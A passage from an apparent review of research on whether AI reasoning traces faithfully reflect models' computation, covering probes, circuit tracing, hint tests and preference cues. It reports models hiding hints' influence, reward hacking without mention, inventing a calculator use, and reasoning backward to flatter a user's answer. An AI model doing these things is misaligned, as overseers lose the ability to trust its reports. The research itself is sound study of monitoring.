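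Huang and colleagues also tried cutting each trace shortly after the first piece of code that could serve as a solution. In code generation, this removed between 31% and 46% of the text, and the effect ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3, depending on the model and benchmark. The discussion after a first draft is therefore useful in some cases but not in others. Cutting traces where they began to repeat themselves removed very little, because they seldom did so word for word. The bug-fixing results support few conclusions, because no version fixed more than 8.7% of the bugs.

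The experiment measures how much of a stored trace another writer needs to produce working code. The original model might have done something different with half a trace. The score depends only on tests, so the experiment can't detect conventions. If a shortened trace led to a function without a docstring, the function would still pass.

### Fluent explanations of other code

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) describe small models that wrote well-formed explanations unrelated to the code they were given. They trained the models to read a program, explain it in English, and then state some facts about it in a fixed format, such as how its running time grows with input size. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to recover the same facts from the model's internal activations over the words of the explanation, and training adjusted the model to make this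 possible.

In the version with 12 kinds of facts, the probe was right 98.6% of the time on average, against 28.6% when training didn't push the model in this way. But the model's explanations could still be wrong. Given selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and moves it into place, a model correctly stated that the running time grows with the square of the list's length. Yet its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and the running time in the explanation was that of a single pass. When Ananthula and Kumarappan repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Starting from a GPT-2 that had already learned English made no difference, and neither did giving the probe's part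 of the training objective 10,000 times the weight.

The researchers deliberately trained these models on programs paired with the wrong explanations, so it's no surprise that the models wrote wrong ones. But the experiment isolates "expected" in the sense of common in the training text. The models wrote the kind of explanation they had seen, even though their hidden states over those same words held the correct facts about the program. A network can therefore contain correct information that its text doesn't reflect. This experiment can't show how often that happens in models trained on properly matched code and explanations.

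### When a convention does some work

Comments and docstrings can affect the code that follows them. A docstring comes before the body of the function, and the comment in the converter comes before the formula, so the model can draw on both, as it draws on a written remainder in the next division.

*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested whether a model's comments help it in this way. Across 88 models, neither the amount of commenting nor the content of the comments tracked how often the code worked. That fits the idea that much commenting is habit. But when the researchers stopped models from writing comments, the success rate of some fell by up to 14.5%, while others improved. They also gave models comments from an outside source:

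| Comments supplied | Average effect on success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | Up 17.2% |
| Similar in form, but describing a wrong solution | No change |
| Coherent, but about a different problem | Down 20.8% |

So comments helped because of their content, and the customary form alone wasn't enough. A prompt can get a model to write comments in that form without making them correct. Prompting models to write equally good comments for themselves failed for three of the four tested, and in the best case it recovered about 24% of the gain.

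In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) trained probes to detect comments in Java code from the hidden states alone of three 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Fifteen pairs of examples were enough for a median accuracy above 90% across the layers. The probes also detected different types of comment, and did best on Javadocs, Java's nearest equivalent of docstrings. Each probe gives a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the presence of comments. The researchers shifted the hidden states along or against that direction, so that the model processed uncommented code as if it had comments, or the reverse. The resulting changes in performance ranged from −90% to +67%.

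Those two extremes are weaker than they look. The 67% gain came from translating Java programs into Python, on a sample with only 12 Javadoc programs, and amounts to 5 correct translations instead of 3. The 90% loss is in a score for how closely revised code matches the expected version. When the researchers trimmed surrounding material from the output before scoring it, the same treatment raised the score from 72 to 82, which suggests that the model still wrote good code but put other text around it. The changes for completing unfinished code, measured on 281 examples, were smaller, between −22% and +19%. Imani and colleagues did not test the effect of pushing the hidden states in a random direction, which they considered unnecessary given earlier work. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

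These experiments used comments that were already in the input, so they don't directly test comments that a model writes. Together with the results on suppressing comments, though, they make it likely that conventions sometimes affect a model's answer. Suppose the docstring helped the model get the formula right, and training on correct answers reinforced docstrings for that reason. Then "for readability" would still be the wrong reason for the docstring if it means readability for humans, because docstrings were reinforced for helping the model.

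### Testing "for readability"

A programmer who counts docstrings with and without a reader, as suggested earlier, can also edit the trace and count again. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used a similar method, inserting text into traces and counting how many of 100 responses per question still contained an expected element. No published study appears to have done this for any coding convention, so the numbers in the following table are invented. They give the share of answers with a docstring for two imaginary models, with 500 runs per condition.

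| Condition (invented results) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | 94% | 94% |
| "for readability" deleted from the trace | 93% | 93% |
| An irrelevant sentence added to the prompt | 93% | 93% |
| A sentence added to the prompt saying that nobody will read the code | 92% | 38% |

With 500 runs per condition, chance alone will often produce gaps of up to about three points. So for both models, deleting the words "for readability" made no detectable difference, and those words weren't causally used. (Deleting the whole sentence would be a different test, because "I'll add a docstring" is a plan that the model may go on to carry out.)

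The models differ when no reader is expected. Model A still writes docstrings, which is strong evidence against its stated reason. For Model B, the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to patient sex gives (93 − 38) / 93, or about 0.59, so at least 59% of its docstrings depended on the prospect of a reader, on the same assumptions as before. Model B's stated reason is largely true, even though the words in the trace don't affect whether it writes a docstring. The prompt presumably affects the docstring directly and separately leads the model to write "for readability". Editing the trace alone would not have revealed any difference between the two models.

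A real experiment would need more care, because deleting a phrase and letting the model carry on may also change the rest of the trace. *Project Ariadne* (2026) notes this about its own method of replacing single steps. The model may also write "for readability" again a few lines later. Deleting words shortens the trace too, so it would be sensible to include a version with filler of the same length, which is one of the controls in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code for data analysis. The irrelevant sentence in the table is a similar control for the prompt. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) has a comparable placebo condition, in which an edit preserves the meaning of the task and so shouldn't change the answer.

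A harder problem is that Model B might be following its training text rather than adapting to its readers. People who write throwaway scripts tend to leave out docstrings, and presumably some of them mention that nobody else will see the code, so a model could learn to omit docstrings near such remarks. To test this, the experimenter could describe a situation that is rare in the training text, such as a team that reads all its code carefully in an editor that hides docstrings. A model that adapts to its readers should then write fewer docstrings and perhaps more comments, while one that follows custom should write as many as before. None of this shows whether Model A's habit came from its training text or from graders. Finding that out would require comparing versions of the model from before and after it was trained with rewards.

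Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general version of the test, in which developers check and train models on how their answers to related prompts fit together instead of judging each answer by itself. To apply this to a trace, a developer finds the factor that the model called decisive, changes that factor in a second prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. A pair of answers scores 0 if the trace explains the difference between them and −1 if it doesn't. For the docstring, the decisive factor is readability, so the second prompt is the one in which nobody reads the code. Model A would usually score −1 and Model B would do better.

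Pres and colleagues also suggest using the score as a training objective. Model A could then raise its score by dropping the docstring when there is no reader, which would make its behaviour fit its explanation. It could also keep the docstring and give a truer reason, such as "I normally add a docstring". Only the second change would make the trace a better report of the habit the model already had. They acknowledge that a model might also meet the objective in useless ways, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend combining it with ordinary training for helpfulness. They expect that language models can do much of the work of writing the paired prompts and judging the results.

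The test only covers reasons that a model gives, so it can't be used when, for example, the model adds a docstring without saying why. That may be the usual case, since more than half of the traces Halim and colleagues read had no passage about style.

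## Textbook explanations of a different computation

Counting docstrings under different prompts tests a stated reason against a model's behavior. For a few small tasks, researchers have also compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 in the tens column to get 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found that the network had computed the sum differently.

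### Two paths to 95

One path in the network estimates the size of the sum. Units that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate another that stands for "the sum is near 92". A second path handles only the last digit. It contains a unit that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and this activates a unit for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path is enough alone, but the only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full picture also includes a path of intermediate precision.)

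The model's explanation is partly right. The network has memorised the sum of 6 and 9, as most people have. But the school method adds the tens digits to get 8 and then carries the 1, while the network gets the tens from a rough estimate as the other path finds the last digit. The researchers describe nothing in the network that corresponds to carrying.

The model seems to add the same way in conversation as it does when given only a sum. The researchers first traced the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", then traced the 95 in the conversation where the model explained itself, and found the same units active in both.

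### How the researchers traced the paths

The method is called circuit tracing, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it in detail. The researchers think a network's neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of up to 30 million "features", of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features correspond to something a person can name. To find out what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums for which the feature was active. The plot for the feature "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a grid of evenly spaced points.

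For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of feature s, and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to feature t on that prompt. If you draw these contributions as arrows and remove the weak ones, you get an attribution graph, a map of the main routes from the prompt to the answer.

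The graph describes the substitute, so it's only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set chosen features in the real model to the negative of their normal values.

| Features reversed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "Ends in 6" | Last-digit path suppressed, rough path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | Last-digit path suppressed, rough path mostly intact, answer 91 |
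| Rough size of either number | Rough path suppressed, last-digit path unaffected |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Answers spread over a range of 5 |

The researchers could disrupt either path while leaving the other mostly alone, which is better evidence than the exact digits of the model's answers. They warn against reading much into those digits. The 98 is consistent with the model adding the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

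The same last-digit feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, so the model apparently uses it quite generally. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

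### Why the model described carrying

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, in which people usually explain a sum like this by carrying. But its training text didn't include instructions for adding two numbers in a single forward pass. The model developed the two paths as training adjusted the network to give correct answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the same account for general readers.

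This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The closest evidence is Ananthula and Kumarappan's experiment, where small models imitated the explanations in their training text despite holding the correct facts internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have had access to information about how it reached 95, because a transformer writing an explanation can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer. But it can learn to imitate people's explanations without using that information.

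People also explain their behaviour with standard reasons that did not cause it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons like "Tide is the best-known detergent". Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason often pick a plausible cause, often one their culture supplies, without consulting any memory of how they decided.

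They support this with an experiment in which participants read a job application and rated the applicant on qualities such as intelligence and likability. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how each had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, estimated how such details would affect their ratings of someone. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the quality. Both groups were very accurate about intelligence, presumably because people in our culture share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports matched the real effects poorly (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11).

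Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails that test, because anyone who knows school arithmetic could have written it after seeing the sum and the answer. An outsider would also guess the explanation "for readability". Even if that explanation is true, writing it doesn't show that the model can report on its own computation more accurately than an outsider could.

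Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Timing is a more important limit on the parallel. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons couldn't have affected the choice. The model's explanation of 95 also came after its answer, but a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can help produce it.

### How far the addition finding carries over

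If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those digits to work out the answer, and its description of carrying the 1 might have been true. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines models in this situation. The researchers gave models partly completed column additions with every carry written out, then changed the carry into one column while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed. They also translated the models' hidden states into the words those states made probable. These included words related to carrying just before a written carry, and the correct number just before a column's result. This suggests that written carrying can accompany an internal computation that involves carries, at least when the prompt lays out the method.

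Researchers disagree about how models add when they don't write out any steps. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cites earlier work that found parts of networks specialised for partial sums and carries, and other work in which models failed on simple variations that a real algorithm would handle. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in a small 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and note that another group had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". For longer sums, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes trained to read the incoming carry from hidden states. It interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and one that is too high as an invented carry, assuming the model adds the digits themselves correctly.

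The carrying explanation could therefore be more accurate for another model or a longer sum. But a model that has learned the standard explanation might write it whether or not it is accurate, so the explanation is little help in determining how the model did the sum.

### Three cases of written working

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three answers for which Claude 3.5 Haiku did write out its working first. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a larger problem. The graph shows that it found this root by computing the square root of 64, as it had written, so this part of its working was faithful.

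In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of any other real calculation either, so the model seems to have guessed. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it's true. They concede that they may have missed some computation. For example, the model could have learned that cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1, and guessed accordingly.

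The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step in the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, the 4 from the user's message and the multiplication by 5 lead to a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The real value, with the number in radians, is about 0.755. A reader would see a cosine followed by a multiplication that confirms the user's answer, but the model had started from that answer and divided by 5 to get the cosine.

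When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although its working sometimes included second-guessing.

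Changing the hint is a counterfactual test that anyone can run without seeing inside the model, and here it was enough to distinguish the faithful trace from the one built around a hint. Other researchers have run such tests on a much larger scale. Circuit tracing also showed how the model used the hint in its working. This matters because a hint could instead prompt the model to recheck its calculation, which would be a much better reason to change its answer.

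### What circuit tracing misses

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose the cosine problems with a clear idea of what they would find. It would be harder to spot a made-up calculation in an ordinary trace without knowing where to look.

The substitute network also reproduces the original imperfectly. For the 18-layer model, the two networks' most probable next tokens matched about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted with high confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they can't interpret those terms. Even when the outputs match, the two networks may use different mechanisms. When the researchers disturbed both networks in the same way, the effects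 were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more over further layers.

Circuit tracing also doesn't explain how a transformer's attention selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. For the same reason, the graph of the cosine problem can't show why the model used the hint.

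Finding a path is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one. The backward route from 4 to 0.8 appeared in the graph and responded to interventions, so it's hard to dismiss. The claim that the model did no real calculation in the calculator case is weaker because it rests partly on not finding a path.

The time needed to interpret the graphs is another obstacle. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the graphs for prompts of only tens of words took a few hours of human work, and a reasoning trace can run to thousands of words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers make such graphs for popular open-weight models, but researchers still have to interpret them.

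### Comparing hidden states with whole traces

In 2026, several groups tried to automate the comparison. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what came next. A small network compresses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, and the method links these lists into a graph of the whole trace. It then builds a second graph to represent the written reasoning and treats a large distance between the two graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on four sets of questions. However, the second graph also comes from the model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence at a middle layer. The method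 therefore compares two measurements of the network, neither of which quite matches what a reader understands from the text.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens to follow hidden states across layers and steps. The lens estimates how a hidden state at a middle layer affects what the model will write later, and gives the result as a list of probable words. They divide each trace into five equal parts and apply the lens at each layer in each part. They then compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find words that tend to go with faithful reasoning, and train a simple classifier to assess new traces by how strongly their hidden states point towards those words.

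For one set of questions, they also plotted the path of the hidden states beside a path calculated from the written text. The two followed more similar trends in faithful traces, especially near the end. In unfaithful traces, words about the question's subject matter faded early, and the hidden states were closer to words for explaining and reporting. This is roughly what you'd expect if the model was producing the style of an explanation without much connection to the problem.

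The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 across five datasets with one model and 0.737 with another, where 0.5 is chance. The best rival methods were more than nine points behind. Small AI judges that read only the text averaged between 0.50 and 0.58, but they had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a strong reader would do.

Results like these can depend on the layer and the model, so a researcher who measures a single layer could reach quite different conclusions about similar traces. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how strongly features of a trace affected the answer at each layer, relative to the first. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical effect fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 of its first-layer value around layers 5 and 6, then recovered by the last layer. The effect stayed stable in Qwen models and fluctuated in Llama-3.1-8B.

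The labels are also a problem. Both detectors were tested on FaithCoT-Bench, where expert annotators decided which traces were faithful by judging observable signs of unfaithfulness. The annotators agreed well with each other, but a trace can be unfaithful without showing any such signs. In the fifth dataset that Wang and colleagues used, a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the misleading hint that the answer followed, which someone could often check by reading the trace.

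A more basic limitation of Wang and colleagues' study is that most of its hidden states don't come from the model that wrote the trace. The researchers took traces from many models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fed them through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to obtain hidden states. Those two models received only the question and the finished text, so whatever the classifier detected must have been recoverable from these. The classifier may be a good way to find suspicious traces. But comparing a trace with the computation that produced it requires the hidden states of the model that wrote it, and for commercial models usually only the developer has those.

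## Influences on the answer that the trace leaves out

Researchers usually use the hint test to find out whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the model follows the cue, they check whether the trace cites it as a reason for the answer.

### How the hint test works

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model doesn't switch to the hinted option, the researcher sets that question aside, since the hint had no visible effect. The result is the share of the remaining traces that credit the hint:

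acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted option where the trace credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

In an example from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D when given a question without a hint. When researchers added fake metadata listing the answer as C, the model switched to C, but its trace didn't mention relying on the metadata. A model's rate is the share of its switches to a hinted answer in which the trace credits the hint, so this case counts as a switch without credit. A model that switched to the hinted answer on 60 of 200 questions, and credited the hint in 15 of those 60 traces, would have a rate of 25%.

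Some of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because models sometimes change their answer when asked again. With four options, the model could also have switched to either of two unhinted ones. If it switched to each of those five times, about five of the switches to the hinted option were probably accidental too. Leaving those out would raise the rate to about 27%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that cues such as a suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning.

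### How often models credit the hint

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with several types of hint. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. One of the more worrying hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it. For hints of this kind, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

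Anthropic also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend. The researchers built training environments that rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, such as a piece of grading code. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in over half of the environments, fewer than 2% of its traces mentioned the hack. In many traces, the model invented a case for the wrong answer. In others, it argued for the right answer, then abruptly gave the hinted one.

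These rates are low, but earlier models did worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on seven types of cue. When a remark about a Stanford professor changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the remark's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The models answered 498 university- and graduate-level questions, first without a hint and then with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints led the models to switch to that answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

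| What the hint stated | Switches | Traces that credited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata tags list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

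(Young also tried reordering the options so that the wrong answer always came first, but this changed only 186 answers.)

The overall rate was 69.7%, much higher than Anthropic's figures. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Rates for single models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted the rate. In the two families with both an older and a newer generation in the study, the newer model had the higher rate, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

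Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "grader". These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, leaving little room for any particular word. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually learn nothing about the hint, even if the model wrote about it in the trace.

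### What counts as crediting a hint

A trace can mention a hint without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) describes one pattern in which a model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." A search for certain phrases will count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge assessing whether the hint was a reason for the answer may not, because the text presents the analysis as independent.

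Young applied three methods of detecting acknowledgements to the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 text patterns found them in 74.4% of the traces. When a panel of three language models also examined the traces that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone, under the stricter criterion, found them in 69.7%.

For the professor hint, the search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the 2,034 traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. They disagreed about 885 traces, and in 883 of those only the search and panel found an acknowledgement. So nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but it is unclear how many gave the professor as a reason. The method also affects which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under one method and seventh under the other.

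Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems to be a better test of faithfulness. The model in the chemistry example had given a different answer before the hint appeared, so unless the switch was an accident, "I also arrive at B" is misleading about why it chose B. A bare reference to the professor might have made a reader suspicious, but the claim to have checked the answer independently will probably reassure them.

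Published rates for the same model are therefore hard to compare. For DeepSeek-R1, they include Anthropic's 39%, the 59% that Chua and Evans found for the professor cue, and Young's 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8%. These studies also used different hints and perhaps different versions of R1. Automated judges can be quite inaccurate too. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, which was possible because most traces didn't mention the hint. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did.

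Some researchers deliberately use a strict rule. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) counts a trace as acknowledging a cue only if it names the cue and connects it to the answer, and tells the judge to decide against an acknowledgement when in doubt. This rule is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it will understate how often readers could have spotted the cue.

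Even allowing for disagreement between judges, some traces leave out the influence. In 1,069 of Young's cases, about 10%, neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor the search and panel found an acknowledgement. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the rates were below 2%, so most of the traces could be faithful only if the judge had missed nearly every mention.

### Asking the model directly

If a trace doesn't mention a hint, a researcher can ask the model about it. Mehta (2026) did this with 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, using hints that always pointed to wrong answers. A program searched each response for terms such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", and for phrases from the hint itself. It found a match in 20.7% of responses to an ordinary prompt.

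That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%, because it includes trials where the model didn't follow the hint. In one such trial, a tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right expansion and didn't mention the tag, which apparently hadn't affected its answer.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced their reasoning. In 99.4% of the trials with the ordinary prompt, the model confirmed noticing the hint. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and deliberately leave them out. But the follow-up question strongly suggests that there was a hint, and a model can find it by rereading the prompt. Mehta acknowledges that this may have inflated the figure.

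The study's other counts suggest that models reported being influenced by a hint much less often than they reported noticing one. In 382 trials, a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta classifies 65 of these as admitted in the follow-up and 317 as denied. Only about 33 follow-up replies in the main experiment failed to confirm noticing a hint, so if the counts are right, most of the 317 denials must have been denials of influence. The models could repeat the hint but wrote that it hadn't affected them, although they had chosen the wrong answer it pointed to.

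Telling models to report hints also led to apparent false reports. When Mehta instructed them to look for hints and state what they found, the program found a match in every response in the main experiment and in 85% to 90% in a later one. With the same instruction but no hint in the question, it still found a match in 150 of 220 responses (68.2%). Mehta counts these as false reports, but some may not be, because a sentence like "I notice no hints here" contains two of the terms on the list.

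Accuracy was also lower with the instruction (27.7%, compared with 43.6% without it), and more responses followed the misleading hint (53.2%, compared with 29.5%). Mehta suggests that writing about a hint draws more attention to it. The study didn't match the questions between conditions, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Merely telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no detectable difference to how often they mentioned hints.

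In these experiments, researchers can't be sure that the model has any information about what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* gets around part of this problem by writing the influence into the trace itself. The researchers asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a reason for leaving Einstein out at the start of the model's trace. One version was mild, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The other was an outburst of hatred for humans. Both usually removed him from the list. The researchers then asked why he wasn't on it, and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

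| Model | Mild reason inserted | Hateful reason inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models didn't give the inserted reason, they offered others, such as wanting a diversity of fields. At least some of them could still draw on the old trace, since one reply described a "highly unprofessional" instruction in the model's private thinking. These are explanations written after the answer, so the rates say nothing directly about traces. But they show that the same model reports a respectable reason far more often than a disgraceful one, when both had much the same effect on its answer. (For R1 the mild reason was the less effective of the two, and the model still reported it more often.)

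### Opinions found in messages and files

An assistant more often comes across a user's opinions in emails, notes or browsing history, and adapts its answer to them, than finds the answer in the user's prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test such cases in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. It has 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's outlook and 100 without. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative.

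The researchers placed the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which a model uses to retrieve things like files and emails. The wording was the same in both places. Some cues plainly summarized the user's views, while others were raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer those views.

A trace had to do more than mention the cue to count. It had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Let F be the share of answers that follow the preference, and V the share of those answers whose traces state this intention. The share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so is then

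U = F × (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those answers' traces state the intention, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Gema and colleagues included only cases where the model had taken no firm position when asked the same question without the cue.

All 15 open-weight models stated the intention more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool result. The gap in V ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo's gap is less alarming than its size suggests, because the model seldom followed preferences from tool results. U accounts for this and was still 3 to 21 points higher for tool results on every model.

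On every model, raw material also produced fewer statements of intention than summaries did. A difference in clarity doesn't seem to fully explain this, because in the 11 models that rated the cues for clarity, summaries kept an advantage of 13 to 14 points after the researchers adjusted for those ratings.

The effect of the cue's location is harder to explain, since the words are the same. Models may habitually attribute information to users more than to tools. If so, Gema and colleagues reasoned, telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information should narrow the gap. The instruction narrowed the gap in U on seven models, widened it on four, and had no clear effect on the other four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became worse at acknowledging cues in the user's message. A reporting habit that an instruction can correct therefore does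 not explain the gap well in general. The judge may also recognise an acknowledgement more easily when it refers to the user.

The traces did little to help another model detect tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each transcript for tailoring, and with the trace it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the trace lowered that rate by one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue was in a tool result.

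These results may not extend to cases where a model chooses to look something up, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves. Tailoring also isn't always a fault. One of the five kinds of preference in the test is whether the user is an expert or a novice, and most people would want an assistant to adapt to that.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

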